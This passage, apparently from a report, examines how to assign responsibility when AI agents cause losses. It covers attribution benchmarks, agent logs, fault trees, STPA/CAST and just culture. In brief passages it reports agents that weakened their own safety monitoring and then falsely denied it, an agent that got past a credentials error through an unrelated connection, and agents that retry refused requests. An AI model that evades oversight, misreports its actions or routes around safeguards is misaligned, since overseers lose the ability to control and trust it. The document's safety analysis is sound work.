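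MP-Bench therefore tests how well a model ranks steps by the number of experts who marked them, with 1 as a perfect score. Each model read every log three times, and the steps it marked most often ranked highest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long logs and 0.79 on short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining three different models raised the best long-log score to 0.50. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse at this task than they are.

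The evidence against single labels is stronger than the evidence about the models. A ranking score gives partial credit, so it isn't directly comparable to the percentage of exact matches on Who&When. The experts also had a different task, marking every harmful step, so two of them could agree on the earliest decisive error and still disagree about later steps. Because they worked independently, the figures reflect oversights as well as real differences of opinion.

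In the deletion example, one expert might blame the agent for not asking which store the operator meant. Another might think that guessing was acceptable because a reviewer would check, and blame the reviewer. Rereading the log couldn't settle their disagreement, because it is about the reference conduct and not about what happened.

### Labels from planted faults

Researchers can also get labels by causing failures deliberately. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) start with a successful run, replay it exactly up to some step, insert an error there and let the run continue. They keep the new run only if it fails, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark. The label is the step they changed. They produced 12,326 failed runs this way, covering 18 types of error and tasks involving text, images and video.

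These labels don't depend on anyone's opinion of the log, but they measure something narrower than responsibility. Suppose again that the reviewer in the deletion example is an AI agent. A researcher could take a run in which the first agent picked the test store, change the choice to the production store, and watch the reviewer approve it. The label would then be the first agent's step. If the researcher instead took a run in which the first agent picked the production store and the reviewer refused, and changed the refusal to an approval, the label would be the reviewer's step. The two logs could be identical, but their labels would differ because they depend on which successful run the researcher started from, which the logs don't record.

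Chance can also produce false labels. Suppose a researcher takes a run in which the agent picked the test store, changes a harmless word just before that choice, and lets the agent choose again. The agent will pick the production store 40% of the time anyway. If the researcher keeps only the failures, they will wrongly label the harmless word as the cause every time. Replaying the earlier steps exactly doesn't prevent this, because the agent makes new choices after the change.

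As with repairs, the remedy is to compare the results with those of unchanged runs. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), *ReplayRCA* (2026) makes this comparison when it scores a diagnosis by carrying out the suggested repair. But *ReplayRCA* notes that an effective repair doesn't have to target the earliest cause. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes a looser procedure that instructs an agent to make an error at a random step and labels that step as decisive whenever the run fails.

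A planted fault may also be easier to find than a natural one. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that doesn't use a language model. The method represents each step by the words and short strings of characters in it. It learns how much weight to give each of these features by comparing the decisive step of each training run with the other steps. In a new run, it adds up the weights of each step's features and selects the step with the highest total.

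This method found the exact step in 90.9% of the text-based runs in *Who&When Pro*. On TraceElephant, a collection of 218 failures that arose naturally in three agent systems, it found the step only 27.1% of the time, even though Duan and colleagues trained it separately on that collection. The two trained methods they compared it with scored 18.8% and 11.0%.

Part of the difference has causes other than planting. The runs in *Who&When Pro* have about six candidate steps on average and those in TraceElephant about 27, so guessing is harder in TraceElephant. The method also learned from thousands of planted failures but fewer than 218 natural ones. Even so, counting words and characters finds nine out of ten planted faults, so inserted errors probably differ in wording from the rest of the run. A high score on planted faults is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a real incident.

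Training a language model for the task also helps. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly improved a 9-billion-parameter model and its harness, training the model on its successful attempts. The improved model named the responsible agent more often than a larger model did, by 4.4 points on the *Who&When Pro* benchmark and 14.2 on TraceElephant.

Planted faults can also have more than one culprit. *POIROT* (2026) introduces a benchmark based on a medical rehabilitation system and a trading system, in which a method must decide whether each agent was at fault. An answer counts as correct only if it is right about every agent. This format suits the deletion example better than a single label, because both the agent and the reviewer can be at fault, but it doesn't measure how much each contributed.

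### What a log must contain

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four kinds of information for each step: the agent's reasoning, the response or action it proposed, the action that took place, and what the agent observed afterwards. Proposals and actions need separate entries because a tool may do something other than what the agent intended. The TraceElephant benchmark provides more complete records than earlier benchmarks, and Zheng and colleagues cite its finding that complete records can make attribution substantially more accurate.

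A common format also helps, because agents from different companies often take part in one run. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, now includes conventions for language models and agents. Huo and colleagues add that developers trying to reproduce a failure need to control, replay or at least log the random elements of a run. But the log of a single run can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the failure, and a summary may leave out the line needed to explain it.

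The published benchmarks concentrate on agents and leave out the people around them. In real incidents, an operator's instruction and a reviewer's approval are steps too, and an investigator can't assess them without a record. For the deletion example, a useful log would answer these questions:

| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| What did the operator ask for? | The exact instruction, any later corrections, and the deployer's standing instructions to the agent |
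| What information did the agent have when it picked a store? | Everything the harness sent to the model, including tool results, and the model's version and settings |
| What did the reviewer see? | The request as it appeared on the screen, any details the reviewer opened, and the times of the request and the approval |
| What did the tool do? | The command it received, its software version and the result |
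| What could have stopped the deletion? | The permissions, approval rules and undo functions in force at the time |

Most approval systems could easily record more than the word "approved", which doesn't distinguish a reviewer who clicked within a second from one who spent a minute studying a screen that didn't name the store. The number of requests the reviewer had already handled that day is also relevant, because people catch fewer dangerous commands after many prompts.

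If the log covers only the agent, any method based on it will tend to blame the agent, much as a method limited to the agent's steps did in Sharma's payment simulation. Reading the log more accurately can't correct this, because the relevant facts aren't in it.

### Agents' accounts of their own actions

Investigators can also ask the agent what happened. The agents at PocketOS and in Antipov's report produced confessions, but agents can produce false denials too. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be a benign form of persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

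An agent may make a false denial because the relevant part of the record was no longer in its context, because its training made a reassuring answer more likely, or because it was deliberately concealing what happened. The denial reads the same in each case, so the investigator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

An agent's only access to an earlier run is usually the text the harness sends it. If that text includes the command that deleted the records, the agent's confession repeats the log and doesn't corroborate it. If the text omits the command, the agent may generate a plausible account of events that never happened. An investigator can check whether an explanation depends on the agent by giving the same log to a different model. If the second model produces the same explanation, the first agent's account adds little.

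Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted is better evidence than an explanation it wrote afterwards. Suppose the agent wrote "the production store also contains test records" just before requesting the deletion. This shows that the name of the production store was in its context and that it didn't confuse the two names. It doesn't prove that the sentence caused the choice. To test that, the investigator would have to remove the sentence and let the agent choose again several times.

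An agent's account can still supply leads, which the investigator can check against the storage tool's records. Those records need to be kept where the agent can't change them. OpenAI could call the denial false only because it had evidence of what the agent had done. A deployer that relies on its agents to report their own actions couldn't tell whether such a denial was true.

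## Fault trees and the control failures they miss

The log of a failed run records only one route to a loss. To prevent the next loss, a company also needs to know what other routes exist and how likely each one is. Safety engineers answer both questions with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could produce it. American aerospace engineers were using fault trees in the 1960s. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that NASA stopped calculating such risks after an early estimate of the chance of a successful Apollo mission was unacceptably low, and resumed after the Challenger accident in 1986.

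### How a fault tree works

The analyst starts from the accident, which engineers call the top event, and works backwards one small step at a time so that causes are harder to overlook. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is either a blockage in the tap or no water reaching it. The analyst identifies these two possibilities before looking at what could have stopped the water, such as a burst main down the road.

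Gates connect each event to the events that produce it. An AND gate means the upper event happens only if all the events below it happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The analyst stops at basic events, such as a broken valve or a person's mistake, when breaking them down further would serve no purpose or there are no data for doing so.

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if leaving out any one event would make it insufficient. Suppose a company loses a file if its main disk fails and either the backup disk fails or nobody ran the backup. The fault tree for this loss has two minimal cut sets: the main disk and the backup disk both fail, or the main disk fails and nobody ran the backup. If a minimal cut set has only one event, a single mistake or broken part can cause the accident.

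If the events in a cut set are independent, its probability is the product of their probabilities. The probability of the top event is then roughly the sum over all the minimal cut sets M₁, M₂ and so on:

P(top event) ≈ Σ P(Mᵢ)

The sum counts an accident twice if two cut sets occur together. Stamatelatos and colleagues therefore recommend a more exact calculation when the sum is above 0.1.

After an accident, the tree also helps with the but-for test. If only one minimal cut set occurred in full, each event in it was a but-for cause, because without that event no cut set would have occurred in full. If two cut sets occurred in full and share no events, no single event passes the test. This overdetermination arises, for example, when two agents send the same delete command.

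### The tree for the deletion example

Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that analysts choose the wrong top event surprisingly often. In the deletion example, "the agent deletes the production store" would be a poor choice, because the missing undo function plays no part in the deletion itself. It matters only if the top event is that the company permanently loses its customer records. The tree then looks like this:

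- The company permanently loses the records if both of these happen (AND):
  - The storage tool has no undo function.
  - The tool receives an approved request to delete the production store, in either of two ways (OR):
    - The instruction is ambiguous, the agent picks the production store given that instruction, and the reviewer misses the wrong request given that instruction (AND).
    - The instruction is clear, but the agent still picks the production store and the reviewer still misses the wrong request (AND).

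A clear instruction isn't a fault, but a fault tree can include an event that normally happens if the route to the accident depends on it. The tree has two minimal cut sets, and the missing undo function is in both:

| Minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction, wrong choice, missed review, no undo | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.072 |
| Clear instruction, wrong choice, missed review, no undo | 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.016 |

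The tool has no undo function, so that event has a probability of 1. The total risk is 0.088, which means 8.8% of tasks end in a permanent loss. The sum is exact here because an instruction can't be both ambiguous and clear. Tasks with ambiguous instructions make up a fifth of the total but account for 82% of the losses.

Analysts use importance measures to decide which event to tackle first. One of these is risk reduction worth, the amount by which the risk would fall if an event could never happen:

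risk reduction worth of event i = P(top event) − P(top event if i never happens)

| Basic event | Risk if it never happened | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|
| No undo function | 0% | 8.8 points |
| Agent's wrong choice after an ambiguous instruction | 1.6% | 7.2 points |
| Reviewer's miss after an ambiguous instruction | 1.6% | 7.2 points |
| Ambiguous instruction | 2.0% | 6.8 points |
| Agent's wrong choice after a clear instruction | 7.2% | 1.6 points |
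| Reviewer's miss after a clear instruction | 7.2% | 1.6 points |

The undo function ranks first because it would block both routes. But the ranking also depends on how the analyst divides the events. If the analyst combined the agent's two errors into one event, "the agent picks the production store", that event would also score 8.8 points.

The reductions in the table add up to 33.2 points, nearly four times the total risk. Like the rule of correcting one party at a time, risk reduction worth counts the same losses more than once, so it is useful for guiding repairs but not for calculating shares. Its rankings can still be robust. In many of the past analyses that Stamatelatos and colleagues describe, fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the risk, and the events differed so much that their ranking hardly depended on precise data.

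### When one cause weakens two safeguards

A simpler tree, in which a loss requires a wrong request, a missed review and no undo function, would underestimate the risk by about a third. The agent sends a wrong request on 12% of tasks, and reviewers miss 50% on average. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of 6%.

The multiplication is valid only if the reviewer is just as likely to miss a wrong request as any other. But an ambiguous instruction weakens both safeguards. Two thirds of wrong requests follow one, and reviewers do worst in those cases. Overall, they miss 73% of the wrong requests that reach them (0.088/0.12).

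Analysts can avoid the error and still use a fault tree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) requires analysts to include any dependence that affects the logic in the definition of the event, in the form "B given A". The full tree therefore has separate events for a miss after an ambiguous instruction and a miss after a clear one.

In a common-cause failure, several components fail together for the same reason, such as a manufacturing flaw or a maintenance mistake. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example with three identical components, each with a failure probability of one in a thousand. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail together is one in a billion. But if 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, the probability is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. That 1% is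 called the beta factor. Analysts use it for shared causes they can't list individually. They give a known shared cause, such as an ambiguous instruction, its own event in the tree.

Ignoring common causes makes extra safeguards look better than they are. Suppose the company adds a second reviewer with the same miss rates, and a deletion needs both approvals. The hurried analyst would expect the risk to halve from 6% to 3%. Even if the two reviewers work independently once they have received the instruction, the true risk is

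0.2 × 0.4 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.4² = 0.0712

The second reviewer therefore reduces the risk only from 8.8% to 7.1%. If the second reviewer misses exactly the same requests as the first, the risk stays at 8.8%.

An AI reviewer might come close to this worst case. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built on similar models can share weaknesses. They also describe a conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them independently. A model that takes "the old test data" to mean the production store may well approve another agent's request based on the same reading. A company can test for this by measuring how often the second reviewer catches requests that the first one missed.

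### Failure rates for an agent that varies

Random behaviour is easier to handle with a fault tree than with the but-for test. Because of chance, an analyst judging what caused one loss can often give only a range of probabilities, but estimating future risk requires only the rates. Fault-tree analysts already enter human errors as a probability per action, and they can enter an agent's choice of store the same way.

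However, the rates may change. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank sources of data by how closely they match the component in use, with mission records at the top and standard reference tables at the bottom. A valve usually keeps the same design for years, but a provider can change a hosted model without telling its customers. If an update raised the agent's rate of wrong choices after an ambiguous instruction from 40% to 60%, the risk would rise from 8.8% to 12.4%. If the model stayed the same but the share of ambiguous instructions doubled to 40%, the risk would be 15.6%. Harder tasks could also change the rates.

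Analysts can examine such uncertainty by recalculating the tree with different values. For example, if the agent's rate after an ambiguous instruction is between 20% and 60%, the risk is between 5.2% and 12.4%. This range helps only if the tree contains the right events, and an agent can act in ways that nobody thought to include.

An agent that searches for a way round an obstacle causes a deeper problem. Suppose that after a refusal the agent rewords its request and tries once more, and the reviewer judges the new request afresh. After an ambiguous instruction, the reviewer now misses at least one of the two requests 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²). After a clear instruction, the figure is 64% (1 − 0.6²). The risk rises to

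0.08 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.64 ≈ 0.105

The extra risk comes from what the agent does after a safeguard has worked. Neither the agent's first choice nor the reviewer has become worse.

An analyst can add a retry to a fault tree, but can't list every route an agent might find. The agent at PocketOS, for example, got past a credentials error by using an unrelated connection. A tree drawn beforehand might have counted the error as a successful barrier and left out the connection.

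Human error creates a similar difficulty. Analysts usually include failures to take a required action, such as closing a valve. They generally leave out errors of commission, in which someone takes an inappropriate action. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that it is hard to limit the range of such actions or estimate how likely they are. Choosing the wrong store is an error of commission, and it is in the tree only because the example specifies it and gives a rate.

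Fault trees also handle feedback poorly. If system A depends on system B and B depends on A, the standard procedure is to cut the loop so that a fault in A doesn't appear as its own cause. An AI agent works in such a loop, because each tool result affects its next action. Analysts can model a few rounds separately, as with the retry, but the tree grows with every round.

### Fault trees for AI incidents

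Mylius (2024) tried to apply engineering methods of this kind to past AI incidents in *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, a four-week course project. Mylius used a language model to infer possible causes from incident reports, and hoped to collect causes from many incidents, find the ones that recur and decide which risks to tackle first. Sidhu and colleagues describe the work as a demonstration of fault-tree analysis.

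The method could save investigators a lot of reading, but its results are hypotheses. Incident reports often omit facts such as an agent's permissions or what the reviewer saw. A language model can fill such a gap with a plausible cause, and if it makes the same guess across many reports, that guess could be mistaken for a common cause. Mylius likewise says the method is useful provided its users account for its shortcomings.

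Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's framework for agent incidents, which Sidhu and colleagues also discuss, gives investigators more specific places to look. It covers the system itself, including its training data; the context, including the agent's tools and any malicious text in its input; and errors such as misreading a request. In the deletion example, an investigator would examine the agent's interpretation of "old test data" and its access to a tool without an undo function.

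CSIRO's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, an entry in the Australian science agency's catalogue of AI governance methods, recommends fault trees to project managers for finding the root causes of AI risks. Other researchers give fault trees to language models to help them diagnose faults in machines. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) contains 126 fault trees, averaging 140 events and gates each, and tests how well a model can use them to locate a fault and recover from errors in conversation. A good score would show that a model can follow an existing tree, which is easier than drawing one for an agent with an open-ended choice of actions.

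### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, criticises the idea that accidents result from a chain of failures. In her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety is a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its actions using a model of the process, meaning its information about the process's current state and how it works. An accident happens when the controls don't keep the system within its safety constraints, which can happen even if every part works as designed.

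In the deletion example, no component broke down. The language model sampled one of its likely outputs, the harness passed on the request, a reviewer with the authority to approve it did so, and the tool carried out the approved command. But nobody had made sure that someone would check which data a deletion covered, or that the company could recover from a mistake.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) provides evidence that such failures occur in real agent systems. The study examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to find where errors entered and which controls could reach them. A text search of the failures of hand-designed systems in the Who&When benchmark also found that in 45% of them, a model provider's content filter crashed the run and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

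Such an answer has no responsible agent, although the labels in Who&When always name one. The finding shows that a method limited to agents and their steps can miss how a filter and a harness interact. It doesn't prove that all these labels are wrong, because an agent might still have made a serious mistake before the crash.

Engineers apply Leveson's model through two main methods. STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) looks for possible accidents in advance, and CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) investigates accidents that have happened. Mylius (2025), in *STPA & AI Control*, divides STPA into four stages:

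1. Define the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback they get.
3. Identify how each control action could become unsafe.
4. Look for the reasons why that might happen.

An approval can be unsafe if the reviewer gives it for the wrong request, or if it arrives after the situation has changed. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applies STPA, a structured method for finding such hazards, to an agent that might smuggle out sensitive code. Mylius argues that the method brings in organisational and human factors that AI safety work often overlooks, and that the leading AI companies have published safety frameworks but don't describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards.

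### The deletion example under CAST

A CAST investigation has five stages. The investigators start by defining the loss and the constraints that should have prevented it. Here the loss is the permanent destruction of the customer records. Two reasonable constraints are that someone must check what a deletion covers before it runs, and that the company must be able to reverse a mistaken deletion. The investigators also write down the sequence of events and the questions it raises, such as why the production store contained test records.

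They then map the control structure. The deployer's managers set the permissions and approval rules. The operator instructs the agent, the agent sends requests, and the reviewer decides whether the tool may carry them out. The developer influences the agent through training, and the toolmaker decides which safeguards the tool offers. The map also includes the feedback each party receives. The reviewer sees the request but may not see what the store contains. The managers may know how many requests reviewers approve but not how many of those they should have rejected.

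In the third stage, the investigators consider each controller in turn and ask why its action seemed reasonable, or was likely, in the circumstances:

| Controller | Contribution to the loss | What the investigators need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Gave an instruction that named no store | Whether the operator knew that both stores held test records, and whether similar instructions had worked before |
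| Agent | Requested deletion of the production store | What its context contained about the two stores, and whether its standing instructions told it to ask when unsure |
| Reviewer | Approved without looking | What the screen showed, how many requests were waiting, and whether reviewers ever learned of their misses |
| Deployer's managers | Connected the agent to a tool without an undo function | Who accepted that risk, and what evidence they had that approval would work |
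| Toolmaker | Let one command delete a whole store for good | Whether the tool could have delayed or reversed large deletions |
| Developer | Trained a model that often guesses when an instruction is ambiguous | Whether tests had covered ambiguous requests for irreversible actions |

The fourth stage is to look for weaknesses across the whole structure. Staff had left test records in the production store for years, which suggests that nobody was responsible for keeping the stores separate. Those old records also make the agent's choice easier to understand. The operator, the agent and the managers may all have relied on the reviewer to catch mistakes, although nobody had told the reviewer what to check.

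The investigation ends with recommendations and a plan for carrying them out. The company could add an undo function, move the test records out of the production store, and show reviewers how many customer records a request would delete. It could also send reviewers harmless test requests to measure how many they miss. Each change needs a person responsible for it and a later check that it works. Otherwise, reviewers might go back to approving requests as a formality.

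### The case for keeping the trees

Fault-tree analysts can reply that their method covers more than broken parts. Vesely and colleagues distinguish a failure, in which a component doesn't do what it should, from a fault, which also covers a component that works properly at the wrong time. In their example, a drawbridge opens unexpectedly because the attendant gave the command at the wrong moment. The bridge hasn't failed, but its opening is a fault, and the attendant is part of the system. The storage tool in the deletion example likewise carried out a command that nobody should have sent.

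Tree methods can also cover management, so an analyst who leaves managers out of a fault tree does so by choice. In *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, Appicharla (2026) uses a Management Oversight and Risk Tree to look for the causes of a collision involving an automated vehicle. This method extends the search from the immediate events to the organisation's decisions. The analysis also draws on research into the mental shortcuts and biases that affect judgement.

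This answers the objection that fault trees apply only to broken machinery, but not the objections about feedback and open-ended actions, which the fault-tree handbooks acknowledge. A tree can include a manager's decision as an event, but it doesn't easily represent how approval gradually became a formality, or how the lack of feedback let that continue.

The analysts' better argument is that CAST doesn't give probabilities. A CAST report on the deletion might recommend both an undo function and a second reviewer without showing how much each would help. According to the tree, an undo function that worked only 95% of the time would cut the risk from 8.8% to 0.44%, while a second reviewer would leave it at 7.1%. To match the undo function, a single reviewer would have to miss fewer than 4% of wrong requests.

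The two methods therefore work best together. In the deletion example, CAST is more likely to uncover the disorganised stores, which the tree reflects only through the agent's error rates. Once the company has measured the relevant rates, the tree is better for choosing between repairs. If it can't measure them, a precise-looking risk figure may do more harm than a list of weaknesses without numbers.

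Neither method settles whether the reviewer deserves blame. In a fault tree, a missed review is an event with a probability. CAST investigators focus on why people acted as they did, partly because people who fear punishment are less likely to report what happened. The company still has to decide how to treat a reviewer who approved an irreversible deletion without looking at it.

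## Culpability in just culture and blameless review

Hospitals and airlines have long had to decide how to treat people like the reviewer. If they punish everyone whose mistake causes harm, staff hide their mistakes and the causes remain, but without any punishment, someone who knowingly endangers others can carry on. In a just culture, incident reviews excuse honest error and reserve sanctions for reckless or intentional conduct.

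### Three kinds of conduct

*From blame to learning* (Badran, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) traces just culture to aviation in the 1980s and quotes the British psychologist James Reason, who defined it as "a collective understanding between blameless and blameworthy actions". Reason argued that most accidents result from weaknesses that designers and managers left in a system long before someone at the front line made the final mistake. But he didn't want a blanket amnesty, because he thought staff would lose respect for a system that tolerated dangerous colleagues.

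In 2001 David Marx, an American engineer, turned the idea into a procedure for hospital managers. He sorted conduct into three kinds and matched each with a response:

| Conduct | Meaning | Response | How the reviewer could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | An unintended slip or lapse | Support the person and change the conditions that made the error likely | Meant to refuse the request but clicked "approve" |
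| At-risk behaviour | A choice whose risk the person doesn't see, or wrongly thinks is justified | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut | Approved without looking because such requests had always been harmless |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a serious and unjustifiable risk | Sanction the person | Knew that the request named the production store and that the tool had no undo function, but approved it to clear the queue |

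The reviewer in the deletion example approved the request without reading it, which suggests at-risk behaviour, but we can't confirm this from the log. If the reviewer knew that the agent often picked the wrong store and that nobody could reverse a deletion, approving unread requests could be reckless. The loss of the records doesn't affect the category, because each definition depends on what the person knew and intended.

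The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that people draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct rather than discover it through investigation. The person who draws it is often a manager with an interest in the result. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* likewise lists disagreement between professions about acceptable behaviour among the obstacles to a just culture.

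Dekker prefers a restorative approach, which starts by asking who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need. *Fostering a just culture in healthcare organizations* groups him with other researchers who argue that punishment stops organisations from learning. After the deletion, a restorative review would bring in the customers who lost their records. It might ask the reviewer for an honest account of the approval, and the company for compensation and a safer approval screen.

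After an outage, software engineers write a post-mortem, a report on what happened and what to change. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, popularised a blameless version in 2012. Its writers assume that everyone acted reasonably given what they knew, and try to explain why each action made sense at the time. A blameless post-mortem can name the person who approved the deletion, but it doesn't judge them. The company needs a separate process to decide whether that person was reckless, whereas a just-culture review includes that judgement.

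### The rules in aviation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) wrote just culture into aviation law. Under its definition, a just culture spares front-line staff and others from punishment for conduct that fits their level of training and experience, but doesn't tolerate gross negligence, deliberate violations or destructive acts. The regulation also requires pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report serious hazards within 72 hours, and gives accident prevention as the reports' only purpose.

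*Article 16 Protection of the information source*, as retained in UK law after Brexit, forbids employers to penalise people because of what a report contains, whether they made the report or are named in it. The protection does not apply to wilful misconduct, or to a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a "profound failure of professional responsibility" that caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety.

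This line differs slightly from Marx's, because recklessness in his sense requires awareness of the risk and gross negligence usually doesn't. A reviewer who had never considered that a deletion might be irreversible could not be reckless, but a court might still find the failure to check so extreme that the protection no longer applied.

Accident investigators leave judgements of culpability to others. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the UN civil aviation agency's standard for accident investigation, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation. Paragraph 3.1, which SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) reproduces, adds: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Courts and employers can still assign blame or liability through their own proceedings. The European regulation also leaves injured people free to sue.

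The aviation bargain offers people protection in exchange for information, and it works best when the organisation could not otherwise have learned of the mistake. An approval system already logs who approved each request, so a company has less need for a confession. It still needs the reviewer to explain what was on the screen, how long the queue was and whether other reviewers also approve requests without reading them. A reviewer who expects to lose their job has a strong reason to withhold that information.

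### How a bad outcome changes the judgement

Investigators nearly always know how the incident ended. This can cause hindsight bias, which makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias, which makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly.

The best-known test on professionals comes from *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991). Caplan and colleagues asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. They also wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that judged the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

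In experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988) on medical decisions and gambles, participants rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information available to the person who decided. Those who were asked thought that the result shouldn't count. These findings make it less likely that people treat a bad result as evidence of carelessness because it may reveal a mistake that the description left out.

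Later studies found the same bias among other medical professionals. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10, where 5 or below meant insufficient. The same decisions averaged 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* tested 191 doctors, most of them emergency physicians. A bad outcome lowered their ratings in three of the four cases. The researchers had designed the fourth as an example of excellent care, so outcomes may affect ratings most when the quality of a decision is open to argument.

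In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people (members of the public, healthcare workers and safety experts) descriptions of three hospital incidents. Each included the findings of an investigation, and only what happened to the patient varied. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 when the patient suffered little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. The share who recommended a punitive measure rose from 19% to 29%. Among the 41 experts, it rose from 15% to 24%, a difference of only four people.

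The effect on responsibility ratings was real but small. Who was judging made more difference. Members of the public gave an average rating of 3.67, while experts with a clinical background gave 2.82. A company that wants a fair verdict on its reviewer should therefore choose the judges carefully and warn them about bias.

In the deletion example, a reviewer who approved everything unread would do no harm on 88% of tasks, because the agent would have picked the right store. If the company investigates only losses, it will treat the same habit as misconduct one time in eight and as normal the rest of the time. To reduce this bias, it could give a panel a sample of approvals from the same month, with the results removed, and ask which ones were unacceptable. If the panel can't pick out the approval that led to the loss, the company has little reason to single out the reviewer who gave it.

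### Whether just culture increases reporting

The main practical argument for a just culture is that people report more when they are less afraid. The argument is plausible, but the direct evidence is weak.

Badran and colleagues trained 70 head nurses at a hospital in Cairo in just-culture principles, and surveyed 400 staff nurses before and after. The head nurses' average score on a knowledge test rose from 61.0 to 88.5. The staff nurses said they stayed silent less often and reported errors more often and more accurately, and the changes were large. But the study had no control group, and it measured reporting with a questionnaire. Nurses whose managers have just attended a course on error reporting may give the answers they think the managers want. Comparing the number of reports that reached the hospital's system from wards with trained and untrained head nurses would provide much stronger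 evidence.

*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of healthcare workers involved in incidents. Forty measured distress or recovery, and staff generally did better where the organisation supported them and didn't punish errors. None followed staff over time to see whether the organisation's response changed how often they reported incidents or near misses. Most of the studies were surveys at a single point in time, so they can't show that the supportive culture caused the better recovery. The review covers only research on affected staff, so other research may contain good evidence about reporting.

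*Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, a review, predicts that just culture will raise reporting rates and calls for standard ways to measure such programmes. Without them, a rise in reports could mean either that people have become more open or that they are making more mistakes. For now, fairness and the harm that punishment does to staff are stronger reasons to treat the reviewer fairly than the evidence that doing so increases reporting.

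### The substitution test

Reason's procedure for judging an unsafe act includes a substitution test. The investigator imagines someone with similar training and experience in the same position, with the same information. If that person might well have done the same thing, blaming the individual is pointless, because the next person in the job would be just as likely to fail. Reason suggested asking the individual's colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have made a similar mistake.

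The substitution test uses a typical colleague's conduct as the reference for judging the reviewer. In the Shapley calculation, this choice of reference cut the reviewer's share of the loss from 0.583 to 0.150. Reviewers miss 90% of the wrong requests that follow an ambiguous instruction, so nine out of ten substitutes would also have let this one through. They miss only 40% after a clear instruction, so a reviewer who missed a wrong request in that case would compare less well with colleagues.

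However, a miss rate doesn't show how many colleagues failed to look. Some of the 90% may have studied the request carefully, but the instruction was too vague to check it against. If most colleagues open each request and this reviewer never does, the reviewer's habit is unusual, even though it made little difference to the result. If hardly anybody opens them, the reviewer passes the test, but the company has a dangerous practice to fix. Passing shows that a mistake was ordinary, which is a reason not to punish one person for it, but it doesn't make the practice acceptable.

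Colleagues who know about the lost records will also answer with hindsight. The anaesthetists in Caplan et al.'s experiment were judging their own profession's work, and the outcome still influenced their judgments.

The substitution test is more exact for an agent, because an investigator can rerun the same model many times and measure how often it makes the same choice. Counting which store each run picks leaves no room for outcome bias. Given the same instruction, 40% of identical agents would also have picked the production store, so the choice was not a fluke. Clear wording cuts that rate to 5%, so the company should look first at how operators write instructions and at what the agent does when an instruction is vague.

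The test also sets no threshold, so the 40% rate is more informative than a pass or a fail. If an investigator asks whether most substitutes would have done the same, the agent fails, because 60% pick the test store. Under Reason's more generous version, the agent passes, since nobody could be sure that another run would go better. But it would also pass at 5%, and almost any mistake would then count as ordinary.

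Operators need the same treatment. They give ambiguous instructions on 20% of tasks, which is too often to attribute to one careless person. The company could make operators select a store from a list before the agent starts.

### Whether the categories fit an agent

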